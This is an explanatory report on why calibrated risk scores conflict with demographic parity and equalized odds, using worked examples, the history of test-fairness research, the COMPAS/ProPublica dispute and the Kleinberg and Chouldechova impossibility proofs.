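# Why calibrated risk scores conflict with demographic parity and equalized odds, and what calibration costs in utility

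## Scores, decisions and three ways to compare groups

A risk score is a number from 0 to 1 meant to estimate the probability that a person has a particular outcome. Courts in the United States consult risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole decisions, and lenders and hospitals use similar scores to decide on loans and treatment. For courts, the outcome is usually recidivism, measured as a new arrest within a fixed period such as two years. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica and the makers of the COMPAS risk score disagreed over whether the score was biased against Black defendants. Researchers have since written many technical papers on what it means for a score, or the decisions based on it, to treat two groups alike.

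Most proposed answers belong to one of three families, which differ in whom they compare. Demographic parity compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other. Equalized odds compares only people who had the same outcome, such as the defendants in each group who were never rearrested. Sufficiency, whose best-known form is calibration, compares only people who received the same score or decision. When the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, these criteria conflict except in degenerate cases.

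### Scores and outcomes

Take two invented groups of 100 defendants each, and a score that places every defendant at either 0.7 or 0.2. In group 1, 60 people have a score of 0.7, and 42 of them reoffend; the other 40 have a score of 0.2, and 8 of them reoffend. In group 2 only 20 people have a score of 0.7, of whom 14 reoffend, while 80 have a score of 0.2, of whom 16 reoffend. ("Reoffend" is shorthand for the recorded outcome. Arrest records miss every crime that never leads to an arrest.)

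$Y=1$ means that a person has the outcome and $Y=0$ means that they do not, $G$ is the person's group, and $S$ is the score. The base rate of a group is the share of its members who have the outcome, $P(Y=1 \mid G=g)$. In group 1, 42 + 8 = 50 out of 100 people reoffend, so the base rate is 50%. In group 2 it is 30%. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) also reports a gap in COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida, where the two-year recidivism rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants.

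A score has calibration within groups if, in each group, a share $s$ of the people given score $s$ have the outcome:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\ G=g) = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ and every group } g.$$

The invented score is calibrated in both groups. Among people scored 0.7, 42 of 60 in group 1 and 14 of 20 in group 2 reoffend, which is 70% in each group. Among people scored 0.2, 8 of 40 and 16 of 80 reoffend, which is 20% in each. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, gave a practical reason for wanting calibration. If a score of 0.7 corresponded to a 70% reoffending rate in one group and 50% in the other, a judge who knew that would have an incentive to treat two defendants with the same score differently because of their group.

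A calibrated score of 0.7 means that about 70% of the people who receive it reoffend, but their individual risks may differ. The 60 high scorers in group 1 could include some people who are almost certain to reoffend and others who are almost certain not to, whom better information would distinguish.

Sufficiency is slightly weaker. The number no longer has to be a correct probability, but it has to go with the same outcome rate in both groups, so that once the score is known, group membership says nothing more about the outcome:

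$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\ G=1) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\ G=2) \quad \text{for every score } s.$$

Renaming the scores 0.7 and 0.2 as "8" and "3" would preserve sufficiency but not calibration, because 8 and 3 are not probabilities. COMPAS scores are also labels of this kind, running in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and what Chouldechova calls a "well-calibrated" score is, strictly, one that satisfies sufficiency. The difference matters little in practice. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, note that calibration within groups implies sufficiency, and that replacing each value of a sufficient score with its outcome rate makes the score calibrated.

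### Decision rules and utility

A court uses a decision rule to turn the score into an action. The rule takes a score, and perhaps group membership, and returns $D=1$ for detain or $D=0$ for release. The most familiar kind is a threshold rule, which detains everyone whose score reaches a fixed cutoff. A rule can also use a different cutoff for each group, or toss a weighted coin for people at a particular score. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) apply these more elaborate kinds of rules to the output of an already trained model, without changing the model. Such adjustments are called post-processing.

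Judging one decision rule better than another requires a utility, which is the value the decision-maker puts on correct and wrong decisions, averaged over cases. The simplest version is accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, allow the two mistakes to have different weights. In court, suppose that releasing someone who reoffends reduces utility by 1, and detaining someone who would not have reoffended reduces it by $k$. For people with a calibrated score $s$, release then loses $s$ on average and detention loses $k(1-s)$. Detention loses less when $s$ is above $k/(k+1)$, which is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad.

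The choice of cutoff is therefore a judgement about how much worse it is to miss a reoffender than to detain someone needlessly. Estimates vary widely, and Chouldechova cites a range from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad. At 2.6, the cutoff is about 0.28, and the court in the invented example would still detain only the people scored 0.7. At 15, the cutoff drops to about 0.06, and the court would detain all 200 defendants.

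With equal costs, the court detains everyone scored 0.7 and releases everyone scored 0.2. The table gives the result, on the assumption that one can find out what the detained people would have done if released. (Real courts cannot, since detention changes what happens next.)

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, would reoffend | 42 | 14 |
| Detained, would not reoffend | 18 | 6 |
| Released, reoffend | 8 | 16 |
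| Released, do not reoffend | 32 | 64 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 42/60 = 70% | 14/20 = 70% |
| False omission rate (FOR) | 8/40 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Detention rate | 60/100 = 60% | 20/100 = 20% |
| False-positive rate | 18/50 = 36% | 6/70 = 8.6% |
| False-negative rate | 8/50 = 16% | 16/30 = 53% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 78% |

Over both groups together, the court decides 152 cases out of 200 correctly, an accuracy of 76%.

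### The same decisions, compared three ways

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and the false omission rate is the share of people not flagged who have it. A decision rule satisfies predictive parity if both numbers are the same in the two groups, which is sufficiency applied to a yes-or-no decision:

$$P(Y=1 \mid D=d,\ G=1) = P(Y=1 \mid D=d,\ G=2) \quad \text{for } d=0 \text{ and } d=1.$$

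The court's rule satisfies it, with 70% and 20% in each group. Papers define the term differently. Benger and Ligett require both equalities, as this report does, but Chouldechova requires only equal PPV. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also uses the name for PPV parity alone, treats FOR parity as a separate criterion, and lists two other names for the pair, "conditional use accuracy equality" and "overall predictive parity". *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) argues for looking only at PPV on the grounds that decision-makers most need their positive predictions to be correct, for instance when diagnosing a patient as sick. That argument fits a clinic better than a bail court, where a judge also has good reason to care about the false omission rate, which is the reoffending rate among the people the court releases.

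Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, requires the court to detain the same share of each group:

$$P(D=1 \mid G=1) = P(D=1 \mid G=2).$$

The rule violates demographic parity because its rates for the two groups are 60% and 20%. A score satisfies the criterion only if its whole distribution is the same in both groups, and here the averages differ, at 0.5 and 0.3. Demographic parity ignores outcomes, so even a court with perfect foresight would violate it by detaining 50 people from group 1 and 30 from group 2. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious defect.

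Equalized odds, also called separation, does take outcomes into account. It requires equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y,\ G=1) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y,\ G=2) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

With $y=0$, the formula compares false-positive rates, the share of people without the outcome whom the rule flags. With $y=1$, it compares the share of reoffenders whom the rule flags, and therefore also the false-negative rates, the share it misses. A court with perfect foresight satisfies the formula because it makes no errors in either group. The actual rule fails because it detains 36% of the people in group 1 who would not reoffend, about four times the 8.6% in group 2, and releases more than half of group 2's reoffenders but only 16% of group 1's.

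The standard false-positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone who does not have the outcome, flagged or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* instead divides by everyone flagged, which gives one minus the PPV, a quantity that belongs to the sufficiency family. On that definition, the rates in the example are 18/60 and 6/20, which are both 30%, so the disparity disappears.

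The same 200 decisions therefore pass one comparison and fail the other two. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* explains the difference by point of view, with sufficiency reflecting the decision-maker's and demographic parity and equalized odds reflecting that of the person being evaluated. A judge considering a detained defendant wants to know how likely that defendant is to reoffend, which is 70% in either group. Defendants who would not have reoffended want to know how likely the court was to detain them, and that probability differs greatly between the groups.

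### A calibrated score can be uninformative

If we replace the score with the base rate of each person's group, 0.5 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2, the new score is perfectly calibrated within groups, because half of the people at 0.5 reoffend and 30% of the people at 0.3 do. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Fairness and Calibration* that the base rate is the only constant score that is calibrated for a group. Simeone (2026) similarly notes in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that, for a whole population, a predictor that ignores all the evidence and always returns the overall frequency is as well calibrated as the best predictor available.

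But the base-rate score is much less useful to the court. In group 2 the court can do no better than release everyone, which is right 70 times. In group 1 it is right 50 times whether it detains everyone or releases everyone. In total, 120 of 200 decisions are correct, an accuracy of 60%, against 76% with the original score. The base-rate score also has a higher mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between score and outcome (called the Brier score when outcomes are yes-or-no). Its error is 0.23, against 0.18 for the original score and 0 for a perfect one.

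The base-rate score also shows that calibration allows very unequal decisions. With a cutoff of 0.5, the court would detain everyone in group 1 and no one in group 2, so the false-positive rates would be 100% and zero. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) regard calibration as generally desirable but conclude that it gives little guarantee of equitable decisions.

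### Properties of a score and properties of a decision

Calibration within groups is a property of a score. Most of the other standard criteria, including equalized odds and parity of predictive values, are in their usual form functions of the decisions, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) observes. To compare like with like, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced a version of the error-rate conditions that applies directly to scores. Balance for a class holds if people with the same actual outcome get the same average score in both groups:

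$$E[S \mid Y=y,\ G=1] = E[S \mid Y=y,\ G=2].$$

This condition is called balance for the negative class when $y=0$ and balance for the positive class when $y=1$. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the two conditions reduce to equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates. The original score in the example fails both conditions. The average score among people who do not reoffend is 0.38 in group 1 and 0.24 in group 2, and among people who do reoffend it is 0.62 in group 1 and 0.43 in group 2.

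Balance compares only average scores, so it is a weaker condition on a score than separation. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) defines separation as people with the same outcome having the same distribution of scores in each group, or equivalently as the groups having equal error rates at every cutoff. Suppose the non-reoffenders in one group all score 0.4, while in the other group half of them score 0.1 and half score 0.7. Both groups of non-reoffenders average 0.4, so the negative class is balanced. But a cutoff of 0.5 flags none of the non-reoffenders in the first group and half of those in the second.

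Hardt and colleagues note that if a score satisfies equalized odds in this full sense, so does every threshold rule applied to it, and Benger and Ligett add that the same holds for demographic parity. But Chouldechova stresses, as do Benger and Ligett, that a score can be perfectly calibrated within groups and still produce decisions that violate predictive parity. A cutoff combines people at different risk levels, and the mix above the cutoff can differ between groups. The mix cannot differ in the running example, because its score has only two values and the decision to detain carries exactly the same information as the score. With more values, half of the people detained in group 1 might have a score of 0.9 and half a score of 0.7, while everyone detained in group 2 has a score of 0.7. The PPVs would then be 80% and 70%, even though every score is calibrated.

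A calibrated score can also lead to decisions with equal error rates. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example with 50 people in each group, of whom 40 have the outcome in the first group and 10 in the second. The rule flags everyone who has the outcome, plus 2 of the 10 people without it in the first group and 8 of the 40 in the second. Both groups then have a false-negative rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 20%, so the decisions satisfy equalized odds. If each flagged person's score is their group's PPV (40/42, or about 0.95, in the first group and 10/18, or about 0.56, in the second) and everyone else's is 0, the score is calibrated within groups, and a common cutoff of 0.5 reproduces the decisions. Balance for the positive class still fails, because people with the outcome have an average score of 0.95 in the first group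 and 0.56 in the second.

Cases like this rarely arise by chance, because the two groups' achievable error rates must coincide at the chosen cutoff. Reich and Vijaykumar aim to construct them deliberately, requiring the score to be calibrated and the decision to have equal error rates. The impossibility results don't rule out this combination, because they place both requirements on the same output.

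## From test fairness to the COMPAS dispute, 1966 to 2016

By 1976, researchers who studied educational and employment tests had defined fairness criteria close to demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency, and had shown that several of these criteria are incompatible with one another. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this literature and matches its definitions to the modern ones. The literature began after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities that receive federal money. People soon asked whether ability tests broke the law.

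A test score works much like a risk score, but it predicts an outcome such as college grades or job success, and a high score gets someone admitted or hired rather than detained.

### Definitions of a fair test

T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed the first quantitative measure of test bias in work published in 1966 and 1968. Her method uses one regression line to predict everyone's outcome from their score. The test is biased with respect to a group if these predictions are consistently too high or too low for its members, though Cleary thought "unfair" best described predictions that are too low. If the same line fits each group separately, a given score predicts the same outcome in every group. This is the regression version of sufficiency, and the two are equivalent when scores and outcomes follow a bivariate normal distribution. Cleary compared the SAT scores and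 grades of Black and white students at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get.

Robert Thorndike and others objected that a test can pass Cleary's check and still produce very different false-positive and false-negative rates when the groups' base rates differ. In 1971 Thorndike proposed judging how a test is used rather than the test itself. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group, even if that required different cutoffs. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that, among people who would succeed, an institution should select the same share from each group. This requirement is one half of equalized odds, and Hardt and colleagues named it "equality of opportunity" in 2016. Also in 1973, Robert Linn described equal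 PPV without recommending it.

The table applies these definitions to the running example, reading "selected" as detained and "succeed" as reoffend.

| Definition | What must be equal | Closest modern criterion | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary (1968) | Outcome predicted at each score | Sufficiency | 70% at 0.7, 20% at 0.2 | 70% at 0.7, 20% at 0.2 |
| Thorndike (1971) | Number selected ÷ number who succeed | None in common use | 60/50 = 1.2 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
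| Cole (1973) | Share selected among those who succeed | Half of equalized odds | 42/50 = 84% | 14/30 = 47% |
| Linn (1973) | Share who succeed among those selected | Equal PPV | 42/60 = 70% | 14/20 = 70% |

In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered the two remaining criteria. Equalized odds requires equal true-positive and true-negative rates, and predictive parity requires equal predictive values for both decisions. They rejected both because they thought each could hold only in unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this reasoning relied on a mistaken belief that equalized odds requires equal base rates. The earlier example with base rates of 80% and 20% shows that it does not.

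### Darlington's four correlations

Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions are hard to compare as they stand, because one concerns a regression line and the other a ratio of head counts. In 1971 Richard Darlington restated them as conditions on correlations. Write $\rho_{GS}$ for the correlation between group and score, $\rho_{GY}$ for that between group and outcome, and $\rho_{SY}$ for that between score and outcome. Darlington's four definitions of a fair test are then:

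$$(1)\ \rho_{GS} = \frac{\rho_{GY}}{\rho_{SY}} \qquad (2)\ \rho_{GS} = \rho_{GY} \qquad (3)\ \rho_{GS} = \rho_{GY}\,\rho_{SY} \qquad (4)\ \rho_{GS} = 0$$

Definition (1) is Cleary's and (2) is Thorndike's. Definition (3) holds when group membership has no association with the score once the outcome is known, so it is a version of separation. Definition (4) is a version of demographic parity. With normally distributed variables, (1), (3) and (4) match the modern criteria.

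In the running example, with group 1 coded as 1 and group 2 as 0, the correlation between group and outcome is 0.20 and the correlation between score and outcome is 0.50. A fair score would correlate with group at 0.41 under (1), 0.20 under (2), 0.10 under (3) and zero under (4). The actual correlation is 0.41, as expected for a score calibrated within groups.

Equations (1) and (2) conflict except in two cases. If both hold, then $\rho_{GY}/\rho_{SY} = \rho_{GY}$, which requires either $\rho_{GY} = 0$, so that group and outcome are uncorrelated, or $\rho_{SY} = 1$, so that the test predicts perfectly. Combining (1) with (3) gives the same two exceptions, which also appear in the theorems that other researchers proved about risk scores 45 years later.

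Darlington's formulas also show that, under Cleary's definition, the correlation with group that counts as fair rises as a test becomes less accurate and $\rho_{SY}$ falls. In the extreme case, a score gives everyone their group's base rate. In the running example, that score has a correlation of 1 with group and only 0.20 with the outcome, yet it satisfies (1) exactly. Under definition (3), the correlation with group must instead fall as accuracy falls. Thorndike's definition is a compromise, the geometric mean of the two, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

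Darlington himself proposed asking which test is "culturally optimal" instead of which is fair. Policymakers would state a number $k$, the value they place on membership of a particular group, and choose the test that correlates best with $Y - kG$. In 1976, Petersen and Novick similarly argued that institutions should treat selection as maximizing expected utility, with equalizing opportunity and reducing disadvantage openly counted as possible benefits. On this view, an institution that wants to favour a disadvantaged group should say how much that is worth rather than look for a parity condition that happens to produce the result.

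### Why the debate faded

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to fairness in selection. Work on quantitative definitions largely stopped after that. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to there being many competing definitions and no agreed way to choose between them. Linn had written in 1976 that every model contained value judgements, which its users would have to address explicitly. In 2001 Cole wrote that about thirty years of research had produced no procedure that could settle whether a test was fair, and that the profession and the public often disagreed about what fairness meant.

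Testing researchers moved to a narrower problem, called differential item functioning. A question passes if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. Test makers could run this check easily because they controlled everything it required. But ability is usually measured by the score on the test that contains the question, so the check can't detect a bias that affects every question equally.

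From 1981, the United States Employment Service reported each applicant's percentile within their own ethnic group, a practice that became known as race-norming. Percentiles within a group have the same distribution in every group, so race-norming achieved demographic parity by construction. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

### What ProPublica measured

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk-assessment tool made by Northpointe, now called equivant. Its exact formula is secret. According to Chiappa and Isaac's *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019), the process starts with a 137-item assessment and also uses facts such as age and number of prior arrests. The software ranks the resulting raw score against a reference population and reports a decile from 1 to 10. Court officials see 1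 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant said that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and do not enter the risk score.

In May 2016 Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in ProPublica's *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica described the method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request, the reporters got the scores of all 18,610 people assessed by the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide on pretrial release, they kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to criminal records running to 1 April 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

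ProPublica defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, the period the score is designed for according to Northpointe's guide. It did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing. To compare error rates, ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as predictions of recidivism because, according to the guide, supervision agencies are more interested in these scores than in low ones. The comparison covered 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white. The table gives their outcomes and the resulting rates.

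| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share with medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
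| False omission rate | 35% | 29% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who did to have a low score. When only high scores counted as predictions of recidivism, the first disparity was larger in relative terms, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

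### The replies

Northpointe answered in July 2016 with a technical report in which William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan claimed to demonstrate "accuracy equity and predictive parity". They compared the complements of the predictive values, which are the shares of high-risk and low-risk predictions that turn out wrong. In ProPublica's counts, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants with a medium or high score had no new arrest, so such a score was, if anything, slightly more often right about Black defendants. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had left out overall accuracy, which is similar for the two groups.

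In a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed 5,278 of the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data. Among those with low scores, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants were arrested again. The rates were 56% and 53% for medium scores, and 75% and 73% for high scores. The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups. Among Black defendants, a randomly chosen person who was arrested again had a 70% chance of having a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. Among white defendants, the chance was 69%.

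These figures satisfy sufficiency only approximately, with a gap of six percentage points in the low category. The gap is larger for violent crime, where 47% of Black and 38% of white defendants in the high category had a new violent arrest. Flores and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of race on either outcome after controlling for score, age and sex. In each category, Black defendants were rearrested more often than white defendants, so on Cleary's definition any bias in predicting arrests would favour Black defendants.

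In their reply to ProPublica, Flores and colleagues judged COMPAS by the definition of bias that Cleary had proposed for the SAT. They took their method from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish, and faulted ProPublica for ignoring it. Chouldechova describes such psychometric standards as widely accepted for judging whether an instrument is free of predictive bias. ProPublica's complaint about error rates resembled the objection that Thorndike's generation had raised against Cleary's definition.

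The two sides ran their regressions in opposite directions. ProPublica predicted the score from race, holding constant age, sex, criminal history and whether the person later reoffended, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. Flores and colleagues predicted new arrests from race and the score. They called ProPublica's version a statistical oddity, since a score comes before a new arrest and cannot depend on it. ProPublica was comparing people who had the same outcome, as equalized odds requires, so this objection, though good against a forecasting model, does not apply. Thorndike had mentioned predicting scores from outcomes in passing in 1971.

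Some of the other objections in the reply are stronger. ProPublica treated an interaction between race and score as evidence that the tool worked differently for the two groups, but its p-value of 0.0578 missed the usual 0.05 threshold, which even trivial differences can pass in a sample of over 10,000 people. ProPublica tested the recidivism scale on people awaiting trial, which matched how Broward County used it, although Flores and colleagues objected that Northpointe had designed it for people on probation or parole. They are right that COMPAS gives a graded score, which ProPublica forced into two categories, but a judge who must detain or release someone also has only two options.

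Both sides' main figures are arithmetically correct, and both pairs, 45% and 23% and 63% and 59%, come from the same eight counts. The two sides disagreed about which pair should be equal. Because the base rates differ, no imperfect tool could have equalized both pairs and the false-negative rates at once. Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar and criminologist, therefore analyses the choice of classification error and the choice of accuracy measure as strategies in the argument.

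### Flaws in the Broward County data

ProPublica published its data, which became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Three years later, Barenstein (2019) pointed out a mistake in it in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*. Measuring recidivism over two years requires people whom the county scored at least two years before the records end, which means by 1 April 2014. ProPublica applied that limit only to people who did not reoffend, so the dataset included someone scored in October 2014 only if they were arrested again. This inflated the number of recidivists by 998, or 44%.

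Removing the extra recidivists, whom ProPublica included by mistake, lowers the overall two-year recidivism rate from 45% to 36%. The widely quoted base rates fall from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. ProPublica's main finding, the racial gap in error rates, still holds. The false-positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. The false-negative rates hardly change, because the extra recidivists had much the same mix of scores as the others.

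The measures that Northpointe preferred change more. PPV falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, so about half of the people with a medium or high score had no new arrest. The gap between the groups grows from four points to six. Barenstein notes that neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues had noticed the mistake, which inflates recidivism rates at every score.

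Other problems with the COMPAS data are harder to repair. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) observes that the data do not clearly record whether a defendant was in jail or free before trial, which researchers need to know to estimate the effects of different release decisions. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarizes a critique by Bao and colleagues, who find errors in recorded race, racial bias in the predictors, and a sample distorted by selection. They also object that new arrests are an unreliable measure of new crimes. *Beyond Incompatibility* accepts these concerns but uses the data so that readers can compare its results with earlier ones. Many papers have done the same, and their COMPAS results are better evidence about a mathematical method than about criminal justice in Florida.

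There are also doubts about the scores themselves. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tries to infer parts of the COMPAS formula from public records. Its analysis contradicts some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contains and suggests that officials may often have computed scores incorrectly. Outsiders cannot easily check these findings because the formula is secret.

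### Recidivism scores in 2025 and 2026

In 2016, Angwin and colleagues listed nine states where judges received risk scores at sentencing, including Arizona, Virginia and Wisconsin. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) names Florida, New York, Wisconsin and California as states that have used COMPAS. In most such settings, the score is one of several pieces of information, and officials can disregard it.

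Federal prisons use a different tool, called PATTERN. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Bureau of Prisons to assess each prisoner's needs and risk of recidivism, and the results help determine which programmes a prisoner can join to earn credits toward early release. *Federal Prisons* (January 2026), a review of this system by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that about 45% of people released from federal prison return or have a new arrest within three years. GAO found that the Bureau missed some assessment deadlines, which are 28 days for the first assessment and 90 or 180 days for later ones, and lacks accurate data on who takes part in the programmes. The Bureau said it agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations.

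Under a 2024 Louisiana law, prisoners already serving sentences can seek parole only if a tool called TIGER rates them as low risk. The law is a threshold rule that no official can override. ProPublica reported in 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some of them would have been ineligible for parole anyway. Seven national experts told its reporters that no other state uses risk scores to exclude prisoners from parole automatically. Most of the inputs are facts about the past, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, so prisoners cannot lower their scores through good conduct. One of TIGER's creators said it was meant to identify which prisoners needed counselling or training.

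By ProPublica's count, the parole board released 185 people in the two years after Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, down from 858 in the two years before. The score accounts for only part of that fall. The same law also requires a unanimous board vote and three years without a disciplinary offence, and the board's director says an earlier reform had already greatly reduced the number of eligible prisoners.

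Many of the people the score excludes will still leave prison early, because state law grants them release for good behaviour. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a new programme in which the board reviews these people's risk and needs before release and decides whether to attach conditions to their supervision.

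## The impossibility proofs of 2016 and 2017, and their extensions

In their dispute, Northpointe wanted equal predictive values and ProPublica wanted equal error rates. Within months, researchers proved that no tool can provide both for groups with different base rates, except in a few degenerate cases. Kleinberg and colleagues posted a proof for risk scores in September 2016, and Chouldechova posted one for yes-or-no decisions a month later. Similar proofs cover demographic parity. All of these proofs are short and rest on the fact that a group's average is the weighted average of its subgroups' averages, which ties the group's scores, predictive values and error rates to its base rate.

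### Calibration and demographic parity

If a score is calibrated within groups, each group's average score equals its base rate. Call the people who have the outcome positives and the others negatives. Among people with a score of 0.7, 70% are positives, so their scores add up to exactly the number of positives among them. The same is true at every other score, and therefore for the whole group:

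$$E[S \mid G=g] = \sum_s s\,P(S=s \mid G=g) = \sum_s P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=g)\,P(S=s \mid G=g) = P(Y=1 \mid G=g).$$

In the running example, the average score is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5 in group 1 and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3 in group 2. Demographic parity requires equal averages, so it conflicts with calibration whenever base rates differ, however accurate the score is. A perfect score, with 1 for every reoffender and 0 for everyone else, also averages 0.5 and 0.3, and so does the uninformative score that gives everyone their group's base rate.

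Matsui Smola and Smola prove that weakening calibration to sufficiency does not remove the conflict with demographic parity. Suppose that each score corresponds to the same outcome rate in both groups (sufficiency) and that both groups have the same distribution of scores (demographic parity). Each group's base rate is the average of these outcome rates over its score distribution, so the two base rates must be equal.

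For decisions, write $p_g$ for the base rate of group $g$ and $q_g$ for the share of the group that the court detains. Everyone is either detained or released, so

$$p_g = q_g \cdot \mathrm{PPV}_g + (1-q_g)\cdot \mathrm{FOR}_g.$$

For group 1 this gives 50% = 60% × 70% + 40% × 20%, and for group 2 it gives 30% = 20% × 70% + 80% × 20%. If the detention rate, PPV and FOR all matched across the groups, the base rates would match too, but two of the three can match while the third differs. Under the court's own rule, the PPVs and FORs match but the detention rates differ. If the court instead detained all 20 high scorers in group 2 but only 20 of the 60 in group 1, chosen by lot, both detention rates would be 20% and both PPVs 70%. The FOR would then be 45% in group 1 and 20% in group 2, because the court would release 40 high scorers from group 1.

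Demographic parity conflicts with equal predictive values only when both PPV and NPV must be equal across groups. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that demographic parity and equal PPV are jointly feasible for yes-or-no decisions. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) therefore goes too far when it concludes that demographic parity and equality of either predictive value together require equal base rates or a useless model.

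### Calibration and equalized odds

Kleinberg and colleagues ask for three things at once: calibration within groups, balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class. Take a group of $N$ people with $\mu$ positives. Let $x$ be the average score of its negatives and $y$ the average score of its positives. By calibration, the scores of the whole group add up to $\mu$. The negatives contribute $(N-\mu)x$ to this total and the positives contribute $\mu y$, so

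$$(N-\mu)\,x + \mu\,y = \mu.$$

This equation describes a line, and each group has its own. In the running example, the lines are $50x + 50y = 50$ for group 1 and $70x + 30y = 30$ for group 2. The groups' actual averages, (0.38, 0.62) and (0.243, 0.433), lie on these lines. The two balance conditions require both groups to have the same $x$ and the same $y$, which is possible only where the lines cross. Substituting $y = 1-x$ from the first equation into the second gives $40x = 0$, so the lines cross only at $x=0$ and $y=1$.

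The same happens for any two different base rates. Dividing by $N$ and rearranging gives

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y),$$

where $p$ is the base rate and $p/(1-p)$ is the corresponding odds. Every such line passes through $x=0$, $y=1$, and its slope depends only on the base rate, so two lines with different base rates meet nowhere else. (Pleiss and colleagues later gave a geometric version of this argument.) Since no score lies outside the range from 0 to 1, an average of 0 among negatives means that every negative scores 0, and an average of 1 among positives means that every positive scores 1. The score must be perfect.

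If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and all three conditions can hold with an imperfect score, but equal base rates don't guarantee this. Suppose group 2 also had a base rate of 50%, and the court had no information to tell its members apart, so everyone in it scored 0.5. Both groups' scores would be calibrated, but the average score for negatives would be 0.38 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2.

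When base rates are equal, giving everyone the common base rate as their score always satisfies the three conditions. A more informative score can also satisfy them if two informative, calibrated scores exist, one whose average for positives is at least as high in group 1 as in group 2, and one for which the reverse holds. Randomly choosing which of the two scores each person gets, in the right proportion, then balances the groups. If people with identical records must all get the same score, which rules out this randomization, deciding whether an informative solution exists is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

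Small violations do not provide much of an escape. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which each of the three conditions may be off by a proportion $\varepsilon$. Either the base rates then differ by at most $f(\varepsilon)$, or positives in both groups have an average score of at least $1-f(\varepsilon)$, where

$$f(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\!\left(1,\ 3\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\tfrac34\right).$$

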